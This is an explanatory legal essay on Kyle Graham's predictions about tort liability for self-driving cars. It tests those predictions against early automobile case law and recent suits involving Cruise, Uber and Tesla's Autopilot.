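# Kyle Graham's predictions for liability rules governing self-driving cars

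## What Graham argued in 2012 and forecast in 2016

Kyle Graham is an American legal scholar who, while at Santa Clara University School of Law in California, studied how courts deal with injuries from new technologies. These cases fall under tort law, which lets an injured person sue whoever is responsible for the harm. In *Of Frightened Horses and Autonomous Vehicles* (2012), Graham identified five recurring patterns in how courts first applied tort law to automobiles, airplanes, radio and television, and Tasers. In 2016, he and two Santa Clara colleagues, Dorothy Glancy and Robert Peterson, cited that article in a published forecast of how lawsuits over self-driving cars would develop.

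The 2012 article appeared in a symposium issue of the Santa Clara Law Review, which also included articles by Glancy on privacy and Peterson on insurance. Techdirt's *Another Future Clash* cited the law school's conference on the legal implications of autonomous vehicles as an example of how many people had begun to work on the subject. Nevada had passed the first law on self-driving cars only in 2011, Google had about a dozen of them on the road, and a European Commission report of June 2011 had found no liability suits over automated systems. At the conference, Sven Beiker of Stanford put fully autonomous cars two decades away, according to the technology writer Brad Templeton, whose account is excerpted in *Notes on Autonomous Cars* by the essayist gwern. With so little to study directly, anyone who wanted evidence of how courts would treat self-driving cars had to look at how they had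 treated older machines.

### Negligence, defects and drivers

Most suits against drivers allege negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. The injured person (the plaintiff) has to prove that the driver owed a duty of care and breached it, that the harm would not have happened without the breach, that harm of that general sort was foreseeable, and that there was a real loss. In road cases, hardly anyone disputes the duty. Lawyers argue about the breach, the cause, the size of the loss and whether the plaintiff was careless too, drawing on more than a century of decisions. Glancy, Peterson and Graham (2016), in *A Look at the Legal Environment for Driverless Vehicles*, note that outcomes are now predictable enough for high-volume law practices, called settlement mills, to resolve many of the smaller claims.

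Under products liability law, those who make or sell a product are liable for harm caused by its defects. In the vast majority of states, the plaintiff must show that the product was defective, but not that the manufacturer was careless. There are three kinds of defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's own design, such as a badly soldered sensor on a single self-driving car. Quality control has made these rare. A design defect is a flaw in the intended design, so every unit made to that design has it. An example could be sensors placed too high on every car of a model to detect a low trailer. Courts identify design defects by asking what an ordinary consumer would expect, whether a reasonable alternative would have reduced the risk, or some mixture of the two. A warning defect is a failure to give adequate instructions or warnings about a product's foreseeable risks.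 An owner's manual that doesn't mention fog might be an example.

How much of this matters for a given crash depends on whether the car had a driver. Driver assistance is automation that steers and brakes while a human must keep supervising, such as Tesla's Autopilot. A driverless vehicle drives itself with no human expected to supervise, such as a Waymo robotaxi. Glancy and colleagues drew the same line in 2016. They observed that Tesla's Autopilot and General Motors' Super Cruise came with advertising about self-driving, but that a human still had to be present and able to take control, in law and in practice. With driver assistance, then, an injured person can still accuse somebody of driving carelessly. Without a driver that claim loses its usual target, and the maker of the vehicle is the obvious next one. (The word "driverless" has misled people before. In the 1910s and 1920s a driverless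 car was a rental car, one that came without a chauffeur, and San Antonio passed an ordinance to regulate them in 1918.)

### The five patterns

Graham put his patterns as things that may happen, and they are better read as tendencies than as predictions about any particular machine.

Graham began by arguing that the first lawsuits over a new device may look little like later ones, yet the rules judges announce in them can last surprisingly long. Legal scholars call this path dependence, the tendency of early decisions to shape later law even after circumstances change. It happens because judges follow precedent, and when only a couple of decisions about a machine exist, a judge will probably cite them.

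Where there is no precedent, courts reason by analogy, and Graham argued next that they may choose analogies based on similarities in form, which do not hold up well over time. Writers have already proposed many analogies for self-driving cars. *Putting the Reins on Autonomous Vehicle Liability* lists elevators, autopilot systems and human beings among the candidates, but argues for the horse because horses and autonomous vehicles both perceive and interpret the world around them. That analogy is based on what the vehicle does rather than how it looks, so it avoids the weakness Graham described. The choice of analogy is likely to affect how courts divide responsibility among drivers, manufacturers and others.

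The unreasonable risks of an invention may also be hard to separate from the benefits people see in it. Air bags illustrate this, though Graham's article is chiefly about other technologies. In a 2009 RAND Corporation report excerpted in *Notes on Autonomous Cars*, Nidhi Kalra and colleagues recounted that federal regulators expected air bags to save about 9,000 lives a year. They actually saved 8,369 over the fourteen years from 1987 to 2001. Air bags also killed 291 people between 1990 and mid-2008, mainly because a bag has to inflate with great force to protect an unbelted adult man, and that force can kill a child or a small woman. Engineers eventually designed bags that adjust their force to the occupant, but regulators began to phase these in only in 2003.

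Kalra and colleagues also gave a hypothetical to show how the problem would reach court. Suppose a crash-prevention system works 70% of the time, more development would have raised that to 90%, and someone suffers an injury that the better version would have prevented. A court could credit the manufacturer with all the crashes the system did prevent, which would give manufacturers less reason to finish the work. Or it could consider only the 20-point shortfall, in which case manufacturers may hold back a product that would save lives. Templeton's account of the Santa Clara conference suggests that the speakers expected courts to lean toward the second approach, and that manufacturers would struggle to avoid liability even for a system with the best possible safety statistics if it had traded one type of safety for another.

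Graham's last two patterns are about who sues. Early adopters' claims may be harder to identify and win than those that arise once a technology has a mainstream audience. One reason is that people who buy an experimental device may seem to have accepted its risks. Garza gives another in a 2012 article, also excerpted in *Notes on Autonomous Cars*. If the test is what an ordinary consumer would expect of a self-driving car, the first buyers would struggle to win because ordinary consumers have not yet formed expectations about it.

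The remaining pattern, which does not depend on owning the device, is that few people sue for a significant period, because possible plaintiffs and their lawyers may be unsure whether any claim exists and whether it would succeed. They may lack what is usually called claim consciousness, the awareness that an injury may give someone a legal claim. Cost also discourages suits. Garza noted that expert witnesses cost so much in products liability cases that many plaintiffs get turned away, since even a win would not cover the expense. The shortage of suits also reinforces the first pattern, because each early decision carries more weight when there are few of them.

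### The first automobile case

Graham's title mentions frightened horses, which also figure in the decision that Glancy and colleagues identify as the first published in a tort suit involving an automobile. The case appears in the official reports as *Nason v. West* in 1900 and as *Mason v. West* on appeal a year later.

On October 18, 1898, a man delivering packages for a laundry stopped in front of his father's house on Tracy Park, a street in Rochester, New York, only fifteen feet wide from curb to curb. He left the horse unattended, tied by a strap to a thirty-pound iron weight. Jonathan West and his wife then came along on a pleasure ride in a steam carriage he had built, which had a gasoline burner, pneumatic tires, a canopy and a smokestack at the rear. The horse bolted and did $17.45 worth of damage to the wagon and harness. The owners of the laundry sued West for negligence in the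 city's Municipal Court and won $42.45, which covered the damage plus $25 for the horse, on the theory that it was worth less because it would now take fright more easily.

West appealed, and in *Nason v. West* (1900) the County Court judge threw out the $25 award. He questioned it because New York law gave a frightened person no claim for fright alone, and because this horse had run away twice before, which made it hard to say what the latest scare had done to its "permanent psychic equipment." But he ruled mainly on the broader ground that a horse has no exclusive right to the road. He quoted Judge Cooley, who had written in an 1876 Michigan opinion that highways are open to new means of travel even when these inconvenience or injure people who keep to the old ones. If West's carriage was practical for travel and made no more noise and vapor than such machines normally do, West was liable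 only for careless driving. As the judge read the evidence, West had driven at a moderate speed and slowed down as he approached.

The judge compared automobiles to other vehicles that could frighten horses. Bicycles had done so without giving anyone a right to sue, electric streetcars had caused many runaways, and a prairie wagon behind four oxen might do the same. As for automobiles, "the horses must get used to them or the driver take his chances." But the judge set aside a New York statute that barred steam-powered vehicles from public streets unless someone went at least an eighth of a mile ahead to warn travelers, even though its wording was broad enough to cover West. The judge reasoned that legislators had passed it with ponderous, noisy traction engines in mind, and that a man that far ahead would never have met the laundry's driver anyway. The first court in this line of cases therefore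 rejected an analogy of form between one steam vehicle and another, which shows that Graham's second pattern is a tendency that a careful judge can resist.

The Appellate Division, the next court up, reversed the decision in *Mason v. West* (1901) on procedural grounds and restored the $42.45. Under the rules in force when it ruled, the County Court could not overturn a finding on disputed facts merely because it weighed the evidence differently, and there was some evidence against West. Witnesses had described puffing that could be heard two blocks away, a strong odor, and other frightened teams of horses. They also said West was going ten or twelve miles an hour and did not slow down until the horse took fright. The judges added that they were not calling automobiles an improper use of the streets. One judge dissented because he saw no evidence of negligence.

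The laundry owners kept their money, but later courts cited the litigation for the principle that had gone against them. When the Indiana Supreme Court quoted the same passage from Cooley in *Indiana Springs Co. v. Brown* in 1905, it cited *Mason v. West* in support. The California Supreme Court quoted the overturned County Court opinion in 1952 and cited it again in 1997, long after horses had left city streets. These citations give some support to Graham's claim about persistence, but the principle dates from 1876, before the case, and the legal database Counsel Stack lists only five later decisions citing the 1900 opinion and three citing the 1901 one. Legislators also moved quickly. New York added a section on automobile drivers to its Highway Law in 1901 and amended it in 1903. In *Murphy v. Wait* in 1905, a woman thrown from a wagon behind a frightened horse could base her suit on the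 statute as well as on the older judge-made law.

### The staged forecast of 2016

Glancy, Peterson and Graham wrote for state highway departments and other policymakers, in a digest that the National Academies published in February 2016. They called their analysis "necessarily speculative" and described the liability forecast as probabilistic. Their reasons why tort law can absorb a new device unpredictably included immature claim consciousness, poor or shifting estimates of risk, and missing or misleading analogies, and they cited Graham's 2012 article for each. They also listed path dependence and chance events. They warned that a single incident may prompt lawmakers to address the perceived risks of a novel technology.

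In his forecast, Graham explicitly assumed that driverless vehicles would emerge gradually, with capabilities growing up to Level 4 on the scale then used by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety. Level 4, the top of that scale, meant a car that could handle an entire trip without a human available to take over. (The equivalent on the engineering society SAE's separate scale is Level 5.) He also assumed that companies would mass-market these cars to consumers, who would eventually buy them in significant numbers, and that the cars would share the road with conventional and partly automated ones for at least half a century.

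Glancy and colleagues left several other questions open, including whether the cars would depend on signals from other vehicles and the road, and whether driverless vehicles would at first reach only limited audiences, for instance as transport for hire in cities. The last question greatly affects the rest, because someone who owns a car that can drive itself in some places decides when to let it, and can decide badly, while a robotaxi passenger chooses little more than the destination.

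Glancy and colleagues expected few cases in the first stage to depend on driverless features, and most of those would concern basic questions such as when a user should have been in control. Suits against manufacturers would mostly resemble those that makers of conventional cars already face. The few novel cases could have an outsized influence, and if they went badly for manufacturers, the companies might press for preemption, in which a statute or regulation displaces tort claims.

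In the second stage, as self-driving cars became common and capable, responsibility for accidents would shift from users toward the makers of the vehicles and software. Plaintiffs would learn to argue that particular programming choices were defects.

In the third stage, most claims would become routine, as claims over conventional cars did between the 1920s and the 1960s. Claims would also be far fewer because the cars would crash less, and some form of no-fault insurance might suit those that remained better than lawsuits. Glancy and colleagues placed the first stage in the "immediate future" and gave no dates for the other two, so their forecast is much more about the order of events than the timing.

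## Who is sued first, and why early claims are few

In the first of their three stages, Glancy, Peterson and Graham expected only a modest number of suits over the features that set driverless vehicles apart from other cars. Few of the vehicles would be on the road, and early statutes and regulations would restrict their use. Manufacturers might also sell cautiously, for instance to institutional customers who agreed to use the vehicles only where accidents were especially unlikely.

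Glancy and colleagues also thought that claim consciousness would lag behind the technology, because people had only begun to form expectations about what the makers and users of driverless vehicles owed to others. Graham had argued in 2012 that claim consciousness lagged behind earlier inventions too.

Early adopters would also find it harder to recover damages because they might seem to have accepted the risks of an experimental device. The defense of assumption of risk can completely bar recovery by someone who knowingly and voluntarily engaged with a risk (Stein, 2022). Stein adds that the first users of AI products are often eager volunteers who know little about the dangers, so they may have taken the risk voluntarily but not knowingly. Hindin (2022), in *Preventing a collision with the future*, thought the defense might work in early cases over autonomous vehicles but would be harder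 to use once the technology became mainstream, which is close to Graham's view. Legal writers still disagree about the defense, and Chamberlain (2026), in *Risks Not Assumed*, argues against applying it to harms caused by AI.

Glancy and colleagues also gave reasons why the lag might be short. Road users already see a car crash as grounds for some kind of claim. The data that driverless vehicles collect could reveal a dangerous feature sooner. A manufacturer's software patch may also make it much easier for an injured person's lawyer to find and prove the defect. How much a patch helps depends on the court. Federal rules bar lawyers from using a later repair to prove that a product was defective, but the California Supreme Court allowed such evidence in a 1974 case against International Harvester.

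### The expected order of claims

Glancy and colleagues expected most early claims to allege negligence by users. Early vehicles would drive themselves only in certain areas, so an owner might turn the system on where the law did not allow it, or when using it was unreasonably dangerous. An owner might also stop paying attention when conditions called for hands-on driving. The injured person could point to a traffic rule the owner had broken, or ask the court to recognize a new one.

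Such a suit could then draw in the manufacturer. If an owner used the system in the wrong place, the manufacturer may have failed to explain the system's limits, which would be a warning defect. Or perhaps the car should have automatically handed control back to the human, in which case the lack of that feature would be a design defect. Glancy and colleagues predicted that manufacturers would try to prevent the warning claims by requiring buyers to train extensively and certify that they understood the hazards.

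They also expected claims about sensors and other hardware to come before claims about software. Most states judge a design by comparing it with a reasonable alternative. By 2016 engineers could compare sensors this way, or soon would be able to, but comparing driving programs was much harder. Hindin notes that the plaintiff would need an expert to explain how someone could have coded the algorithm better, and that only large losses would justify the cost. Glancy and colleagues made an exception for software that did something plainly wrong, such as running a red light or turning into oncoming traffic.

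Liability is expected to shift toward the makers of vehicles and software in the second stage, so the forecast does not imply heavy early liability for manufacturers. Even after the shift, Glancy and colleagues expected defect claims to be less common than negligence suits against drivers are today, because the vehicles would crash less.

### Test cars and robotaxis

Motorcyclist Oscar Nilsson filed the first known suit over a self-driving car. On December 7, 2017, he collided in San Francisco with a Chevrolet Bolt that General Motors was testing through its subsidiary Cruise. He sued GM in federal court less than seven weeks later. According to Inside INdiana Business' *Autonomous Vehicle Accidents*, his only claim was negligence. The complaint alleged that the car itself "drove in such a negligent manner that it veered into an adjacent lane."

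A human test driver was in the Bolt, as California required. Nilsson's law firm quotes the complaint as alleging that this driver "commanded the self-driving vehicle to change lanes" (Lemberg 2018, *Lemberg Law Sues General Motors for Injuries from a Self-Driving Car*). Yet Nilsson did not sue the driver. Inside INdiana Business points out that he had little to gain from doing so, since the driver worked for the manufacturer, which had to show that it could pay a judgment of up to $5 million before getting a testing permit.

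GM gave regulators a different account of the crash. It said the Bolt had begun to merge left but returned to the center lane at 12 miles an hour because the gap was closing. According to GM, Nilsson had been riding between two lanes of cars, then moved into the center lane at about 17 miles an hour and glanced off the Bolt's side. Insurance Journal (2018) reported that GM said a police report put him at fault, and that his lawyer replied that he never received a citation. The two sides settled on undisclosed terms about four months after he sued.

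Glancy and colleagues correctly predicted that an early suit would allege careless driving, but they expected the defendant to be a user because they assumed the cars would be sold to consumers. GM both built the Bolt and employed the person supervising it, so it was the maker and, in effect, the user. When manufacturers run their own vehicles, an injured person can have good reason to sue them from the start.

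In a similar but fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, on March 18, 2018, an Uber test vehicle driving itself at night struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The backup driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking down until just before the impact. Uber settled with Herzberg's family within eleven days, according to *Uber Settles With Family of Victim Killed in Self-Driving Car Accident* (Vanian, 2018). The family's lawyer did not reveal the terms.

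Only the driver faced criminal charges. KQED (2019) reported that an Arizona prosecutor found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber as a corporation. Prosecutors then charged Vasquez, the driver, with negligent homicide, and she pleaded not guilty, according to DW's *Safety driver charged in fatal Uber crash* (2020). In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

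The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates major crashes, named her failure to watch the road as the main cause, but it also criticized Uber's safety procedures and its oversight of drivers. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that Uber's system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but could not work out what she was or that she was heading into the car's path. Uber had also turned off the car's automatic emergency braking and relied on the human to step in. A lawyer could have used those facts to build a case about the software's design, but the settlement made that unnecessary.

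Nilsson's crash and Herzberg's death both involved prototypes with a human supervising, but the Cruise vehicle in the October 2023 injury was fully driverless. Cruise was a large business by then, and Fortune (2024) reports that it grew to nearly 4,000 employees. A human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street, threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, and fled. The robotaxi struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about twenty feet as it tried to pull over. She settled with Cruise, so no jury decided whether the attempt to pull over amounted to a defect. Glancy and colleagues expected lawyers to reach such questions about software last.

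All three injured people were bystanders who had not chosen to use the technology, so a company could hardly argue that they had accepted its risks. It could still argue that they had been careless. GM blamed Nilsson's riding, and the NTSB listed Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk among the contributing factors in her death.

Nilsson sued quickly and the Herzberg family settled even more quickly. Their cases give little sign that immature claim consciousness held bystanders back, and fit better with the observation that people already think of claims when cars crash. But both cases were conspicuous, and they can't show how many people with smaller injuries never called a lawyer. There may not have been many, and few suits are to be expected when few crashes hurt anyone. Insurance Journal counted roughly 40 crashes involving self-driving vehicles in reports to California regulators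 between January 2017 and June 2018. Cruise vehicles were involved in 33 of them, and state records did not list Cruise as at fault in any. Inside INdiana Business, using a slightly different set of reports, found that apart from Nilsson's crash, almost all were low-speed collisions with minor injuries or none.

### Tesla owners and passengers

Suits over Tesla's Autopilot are only indirect evidence about the forecast, because Autopilot assists a human driver and the forecast concerned driverless vehicles. But they show how juries respond when the plaintiffs were inside the car, and when a human was supposed to be in charge of it.

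Justine Hsu's Model S swerved into a curb on a Los Angeles street in 2019 while on Autopilot. She said the air bag had fractured her jaw and knocked out teeth. In 2020 she sued Tesla for more than $3 million, alleging negligence, fraud, breach of contract, and defects in the design of both Autopilot and the air bag (Nayak and Schneider, 2023, *Driver who claimed Tesla’s Autopilot caused a crash*). Tesla answered that it warned drivers in its manual not to use Autopilot on city streets.

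In April 2023 the jury awarded her nothing. It found that the air bag had performed safely and that Tesla had not intentionally failed to disclose facts. Jurors told Roy, Levine and Jin (*Tesla wins bellwether trial over Autopilot car crash*, 2023) that Tesla had clearly warned that the car could not drive itself, and that they blamed driver distraction. Their reasoning resembles assumption of risk. An early user who has read, or should have read, that a system needs supervision will struggle to blame the manufacturer for their own failure to supervise it.

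The second trial concerned a fatal crash in 2019. Micah Lee's Model 3 left a highway east of Los Angeles at 65 miles an hour, hit a palm tree and burst into flames. Lee died, and his passengers, Lindsay Molander and her eight-year-old son, were seriously injured. The passengers sued Tesla for $400 million. FOX 11 Los Angeles' *Tesla wins jury trial over autopilot in fatal California crash* (2023) quotes their complaint, which blamed "negligent design, manufacture, assembly, testing and marketing."

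Carrier Management (2023) reported that the jury had to decide only whether a manufacturing defect had affected the steering. The plaintiffs' lawyer showed jurors a 2017 Tesla safety analysis that listed "incorrect steering command" as a defect. Tesla replied that the analysis dealt with theoretical problems. According to Fortune (2023), its lawyer also argued that the wheel could not have turned so far, so fast unless someone in the car had helped turn it. The company said that Lee had been drinking and that Autopilot might not have been on. On October 31, 2023, the jury found for Tesla, nine to three.

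Matthew Wansley, a law professor and former general counsel of a self-driving startup, told Carrier Management that he would have found the question confusing as a juror. The question also limits what anyone can learn about Autopilot from the verdict, because the jurors never had to decide whether the design was reasonable.

Walter Huang, an Apple engineer, died in March 2018 when his Model X veered off a highway in Mountain View, California, and hit a barrier at about 71 miles an hour. His family sued Tesla the next year for negligence, wrongful death and strict liability (liability for a defect without proof of carelessness). They said Tesla should have known the car was likely to leave its lane and hit fixed objects, and should have issued a recall or a warning. Their lawyer told Fortune (2019) that Tesla was "beta testing its Autopilot software on live drivers." Glancy and colleagues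 had expected a technology's experimental character to count against early adopters who sued, but the family's lawyer used it to accuse the manufacturer.

No jury heard the argument because Tesla settled on April 8, 2024, the day before the trial was due to start, for a sum not revealed in the court papers (Associated Press, 2024). Bloomberg's *Tesla Settles Over Fatal Autopilot Crash on Eve of Trial* (2024) notes that the NTSB thought Huang had probably been distracted by a game on his phone. The agency also counted Autopilot among the probable causes, according to Axios' *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot crash lawsuit* (2024).

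Hsu could not sue the user for carelessness because she was the user. In suits by occupants like her, the user's negligence is instead a strong defense for the manufacturer. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, told Carrier Management that the two verdicts of 2023 showed juries still thought of the human in the driver's seat as "where the buck stops." The forecast was only partly right about the kinds of claim in these cases. Warnings and hardware did feature early, but Hsu and Huang's family challenged Autopilot itself from the outset, without waiting for simpler claims to make such suits easier.

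A bystander hit by a car on Autopilot can sue both the driver and Tesla. The driver has often been the more obvious target, including in criminal cases. After a Tesla on Autopilot ran a red light in California in 2019 and killed two people in another car, prosecutors charged its driver with vehicular manslaughter. But when a bystander sues, Tesla loses two of its best defenses against an owner's claim, because the bystander received no warnings and did not misuse the system. In 2025 a federal jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* found the company partly responsible for a bystander's death.

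Robertson had argued in *Litigating Partial Autonomy* (2024) that courts could already reach results of this kind. Products liability and comparative fault (the rules for dividing blame) let a jury hold both the carmaker and the person in the driver's seat liable, although carmakers say that person bears full responsibility. She also argued that partial automation leads drivers to over-rely on it and slows their reactions, so the manufacturer may be responsible for some of the inattention it blames on drivers. With driver assistance, then, liability shifts toward manufacturers only as juries become willing to assign less of the blame to the driver. A robotaxi has no human driver to blame, so its operator is exposed to liability from the first crash. *Benavides* is therefore weak evidence for the shift that Glancy and colleagues described.

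### Settlements and precedent

Vanian observed that by settling, Uber had "dodged the possibility of the courts establishing a legal precedent." GM's settlement similarly left open whether a car can be negligent, and Cruise's left open how a driverless car should behave after hitting someone. Graham's argument about path dependence requires courts to decide early cases and publish reasons that later judges can cite. The frightened-horse suit in Rochester produced two published opinions, but most of the newer cases over deaths and serious injuries ended in private agreements.

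Trials did little more to create precedent. A jury's verdict does not bind other courts, as Roy and colleagues noted about the verdict in Hsu's case. It can still affect what lawyers expect, and Robertson told them that early cases "give an indication of how later cases are likely to go." After the Molander verdict, an industry analyst concluded that anyone would have a hard time beating Tesla in court on a liability claim. Within six months, however, Tesla had settled with Huang's family, apparently its first settlement of an Autopilot case, and it lost *Benavides* the following year.

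Settlements can also distort the record. A company that faces many similar suits can settle the ones it fears and take the others to trial, so the decided cases may make manufacturers look safer from liability than they are. It is hard to tell whether Tesla did this. Huang's apparent distraction would have helped Tesla's defense, but the trial would also have been the company's most prominent yet.

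Settlements seem to have delayed the effect Graham described but not disproved it, because the judge who writes the first full opinion on a driverless crash will still have few earlier opinions to follow.

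## What makes a self-driving system defective

A judge in a self-driving car case will probably have to decide what counts as a design defect in the driving system. American courts use two tests for design defects, and the outcome of a case can depend on which one the court applies.

### The two tests

Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when used as intended or in another way the manufacturer could reasonably foresee. Under the risk-utility test, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risk and leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe.

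Suppose a robotaxi is going 30 miles an hour on a wet evening when a cyclist rides out from behind a parked van. The radar detects her at once, but the software waits half a second for a camera to confirm that something is there before it brakes hard. The car travels 22 feet during the delay, then hits her and breaks her leg. The engineers chose the delay because an earlier version of the software kept braking for steam and plastic bags.

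Under the consumer-expectations test, the cyclist's lawyer would argue that anyone would expect a driverless car to brake for a cyclist it has detected. The company would reply that ordinary people don't know how quickly a car can tell a cyclist from a cloud of steam. If the judge agreed with the company, the jury might not consider the claim under this test.

Under the risk-utility test, the lawyer would need an expert to propose a specific alternative, such as braking gently in response to the radar signal until the camera catches up. The two sides would then argue about its effects. If the change would prevent twelve injuries to cyclists for every three it caused in rear-end collisions, the cyclist would have a strong case. If the numbers were reversed, a jury could find the delay reasonable even though it led to her injury.

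In their 2016 forecast, Glancy, Peterson and Graham noted that few states relied on consumer expectations alone. Most mainly used some form of risk-utility test, though their courts often counted consumers' expectations as one factor. According to Clune's *The Contemporary Case for Consumer Expectations* (2024), about half the states have now dropped or restricted the consumer-expectations test.

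California kept both the consumer-expectations test and the risk-benefit test. Its Supreme Court held in *Barker v. Lull* (1978) that a design is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect or if its benefits do not outweigh its risks. But according to the guidance in Justia's *CACI No. 1203. Strict Liability* (2003), the state's standard jury instruction, the judge must first decide whether the consumer-expectations test suits the product.

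A claim can fail at that step. In *Harcourt v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), a California Court of Appeal case, Mallory Harcourt had owned her Model X for four days when she left the key fob inside. Her two-year-old son climbed in and started the car, which hit her. She relied only on the consumer expectations test and lost. According to a summary by Notice Registry, the trial judge thought ordinary consumers could not form minimum safety expectations about such an unusual event in a car with complex, nonstandard systems. The appeal court agreed that the test did not apply and held that she had given up the alternative theory, so no jury weighed the design against a safer one.

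Although the case did not involve self-driving, the court certified its opinion for publication, so manufacturers can now cite it when a plaintiff relies on what people expect of an automated car. If judges accept the comparison, a dispute about a toddler and a key fob will have helped shape the law on driverless vehicles through the kind of accident of timing that Graham described in 2012.

### Human driving as a benchmark

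The cyclist's expert would need data on how well the alternative worked. Driving programs are hard to compare without such data, so Glancy and colleagues expected subtle legal challenges to software to come late. They expected the first of these claims to address both what the sensors should have noticed and how the software should have responded, and later claims to focus on the software. Some would involve moral choices, such as a program that protects a passenger by putting a pedestrian at risk. Judges might have to decide whether an alternative program was reasonable before a jury could consider it.

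If a car made an obvious error, such as running a red light or cutting across a sidewalk while turning, Glancy and colleagues expected courts to ask only whether it had departed substantially from how careful people usually drive in similar conditions. They cited a rule in the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law, under which a jury may infer a defect from the accident itself if such accidents ordinarily result from defects and nothing else fully explains this one.

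Comparing a driverless car to a human driver is itself an analogy, and Graham warned in 2012 that courts may choose analogies based on resemblances that do not hold up. A driverless car must obey the same signals as a human driver, so the comparison makes sense when a car runs a red light. But people and machines fail in different ways. Uber's test car detected Elaine Herzberg but failed to classify her correctly, a mistake that few people watching the road would make.

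Machines can also do things that people can't. In the invented crash, most drivers would take more than half a second to react, so a comparison with human driving would favor the company, but the risk-utility test might still favor the cyclist.

Courts could also keep the human-driver benchmark after it has stopped being useful. Glancy and colleagues thought all vehicles might have to be driverless before the next century begins. Courts would then have no current human driving to compare the cars with, but decades of precedent might still require the comparison.

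### Benavides v. Tesla

A jury considered several of these questions in *Benavides v. Tesla*, although the car had driver assistance and was not driverless. Before trial, Beth Bloom, the federal judge in Florida who heard the case, set out the facts in her *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025).

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving his Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot limited the car to 45 miles an hour on that road, but McGee pressed the accelerator and sped up to 62 while the car kept steering itself. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car detected a stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, but it did not brake or warn him. It went through the intersection and hit the Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend,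 Dillon Angulo, was severely injured.

McGee told the police that he had looked down and run the stop sign. He later testified that he knew the car was not self-driving, but had expected it to stop for a parked car. In three months of owning the car, he had 23 "strikeouts," in which Autopilot shut off because he was not paying attention. He would often pull over, shift into park and back into drive, and turn Autopilot on again.

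The plaintiffs sued McGee separately and settled with him (Fortune, 2025). Their claims against Tesla were manufacturing defect, design defect, failure to warn and negligent misrepresentation. Bloom dismissed the manufacturing and misrepresentation claims but let the design and warning claims go to trial, along with a request for punitive damages, which punish a defendant rather than compensate a victim.

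The design claim had three main parts. First, drivers could turn on Autopilot on roads it was not designed for. Tesla's manual limited the steering feature to highways and limited-access roads, but the car did not enforce that limit. The plaintiffs pointed out that General Motors' Super Cruise already could not be activated on unsuitable roads, and that the NTSB had recommended such limits in 2017.

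Second, they argued that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive. It checked for hands by measuring force on the steering wheel, and owners had learned to get around this check by wedging an orange or a water bottle into the wheel, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. Third, they argued that the car had detected the obstacles but had not responded to them.

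Tesla replied that in 2019 the industry left drivers to decide when to use such systems, and that Tesla's emergency braking was designed for vehicles ahead in the same lane, not for the side of a parked one. The plaintiffs' experts conceded that McGee might have reached for his phone without Autopilot, and that locking him out of it would not have stopped him from speeding. But they argued that Autopilot had made him complacent, and that without it he would probably have been watching the road. Bloom thought a jury could reasonably accept this, since an accident can have more than one cause.

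The warning claim was that Tesla had not adequately explained Autopilot's limits. Tesla answered that everyone knows the danger of not watching the road, and that it had still warned drivers in the manual and on the car's screen.

Florida law lets plaintiffs prove a design defect under the consumer-expectations test, the risk-utility test, or both, and Bloom's pretrial ruling did not limit the Tesla plaintiffs to one. They argued that Tesla had led drivers to expect protection from their own carelessness, which fits the consumer-expectations test, and they cited Super Cruise as a reasonable alternative design, which fits the risk-utility test.

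On August 1, 2025, the jury found for the plaintiffs, assigning 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett in *Tesla's "Nuclear" Verdict* (2025). Jurors set compensatory damages at about $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million. They added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, bringing its total to $243 million.

Tesla (2025) asked Bloom to overturn the verdict, order a new trial or reduce the damages, arguing among other things that McGee was the sole cause of the crash. She refused in February 2026, and Insurance Journal quotes her as saying the trial evidence "more than supports" the verdict.

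Tesla then appealed to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit. In July 2026 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia supported the appeal, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. They argued that if the liability finding stands, the court should at least cut the punitive award to three times Tesla's share of the compensatory damages. The $200 million punitive award is less than three times the full $129 million in compensatory damages but nearly five times Tesla's share, so whether a three-to-one limit would reduce it may depend on which figure the judges use.

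Business groups also supported Tesla in the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), arguing that the verdict fails under both tests. They wrote that ordinary consumers in 2019 did not expect the missing features, and that automatic braking for hazards outside the lane could have made cars stop for nonexistent threats and get hit from behind. They also cited a Florida statute that requires courts to judge a design by the state of the art when the product was made. One disagreement is whether an alternative design must be common in the industry or only feasible. Super Cruise is good evidence that restricting Autopilot to certain roads was feasible, but it does not show that the restriction was common. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce lists the appeal as pending.

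*Benavides* supports Glancy and colleagues' forecast of early claims. They expected owners to use automation where they shouldn't, and plaintiffs then to blame the manufacturer for poor warnings and for not building in a safeguard. The evidence also supports their view that software is hard to challenge. The plaintiffs could compare Autopilot's lack of road limits with Super Cruise, but on braking, their expert Mary Cummings could not say whether the emergency system had failed by itself or Autopilot had suppressed it. The jury found for the plaintiffs anyway, so opaque software may be less of an obstacle at trial than Glancy and colleagues implied.

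The case is a poor test of the human-driver benchmark because stopping was McGee's job, and he knew it. The car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light, the kind of error that Glancy and colleagues thought would be hard to defend. If a robotaxi did the same thing, its maker would have very little defense.

The hope that crash data would quickly expose dangerous features also needs qualifying, because data can speed up a claim only if the injured person can get it. Tesla told the plaintiffs that certain data from the crash did not exist, but an independent researcher later recovered it. Electrek reports that Judge Bloom sanctioned the company in October 2025 for "willful" and "deliberate" violations.

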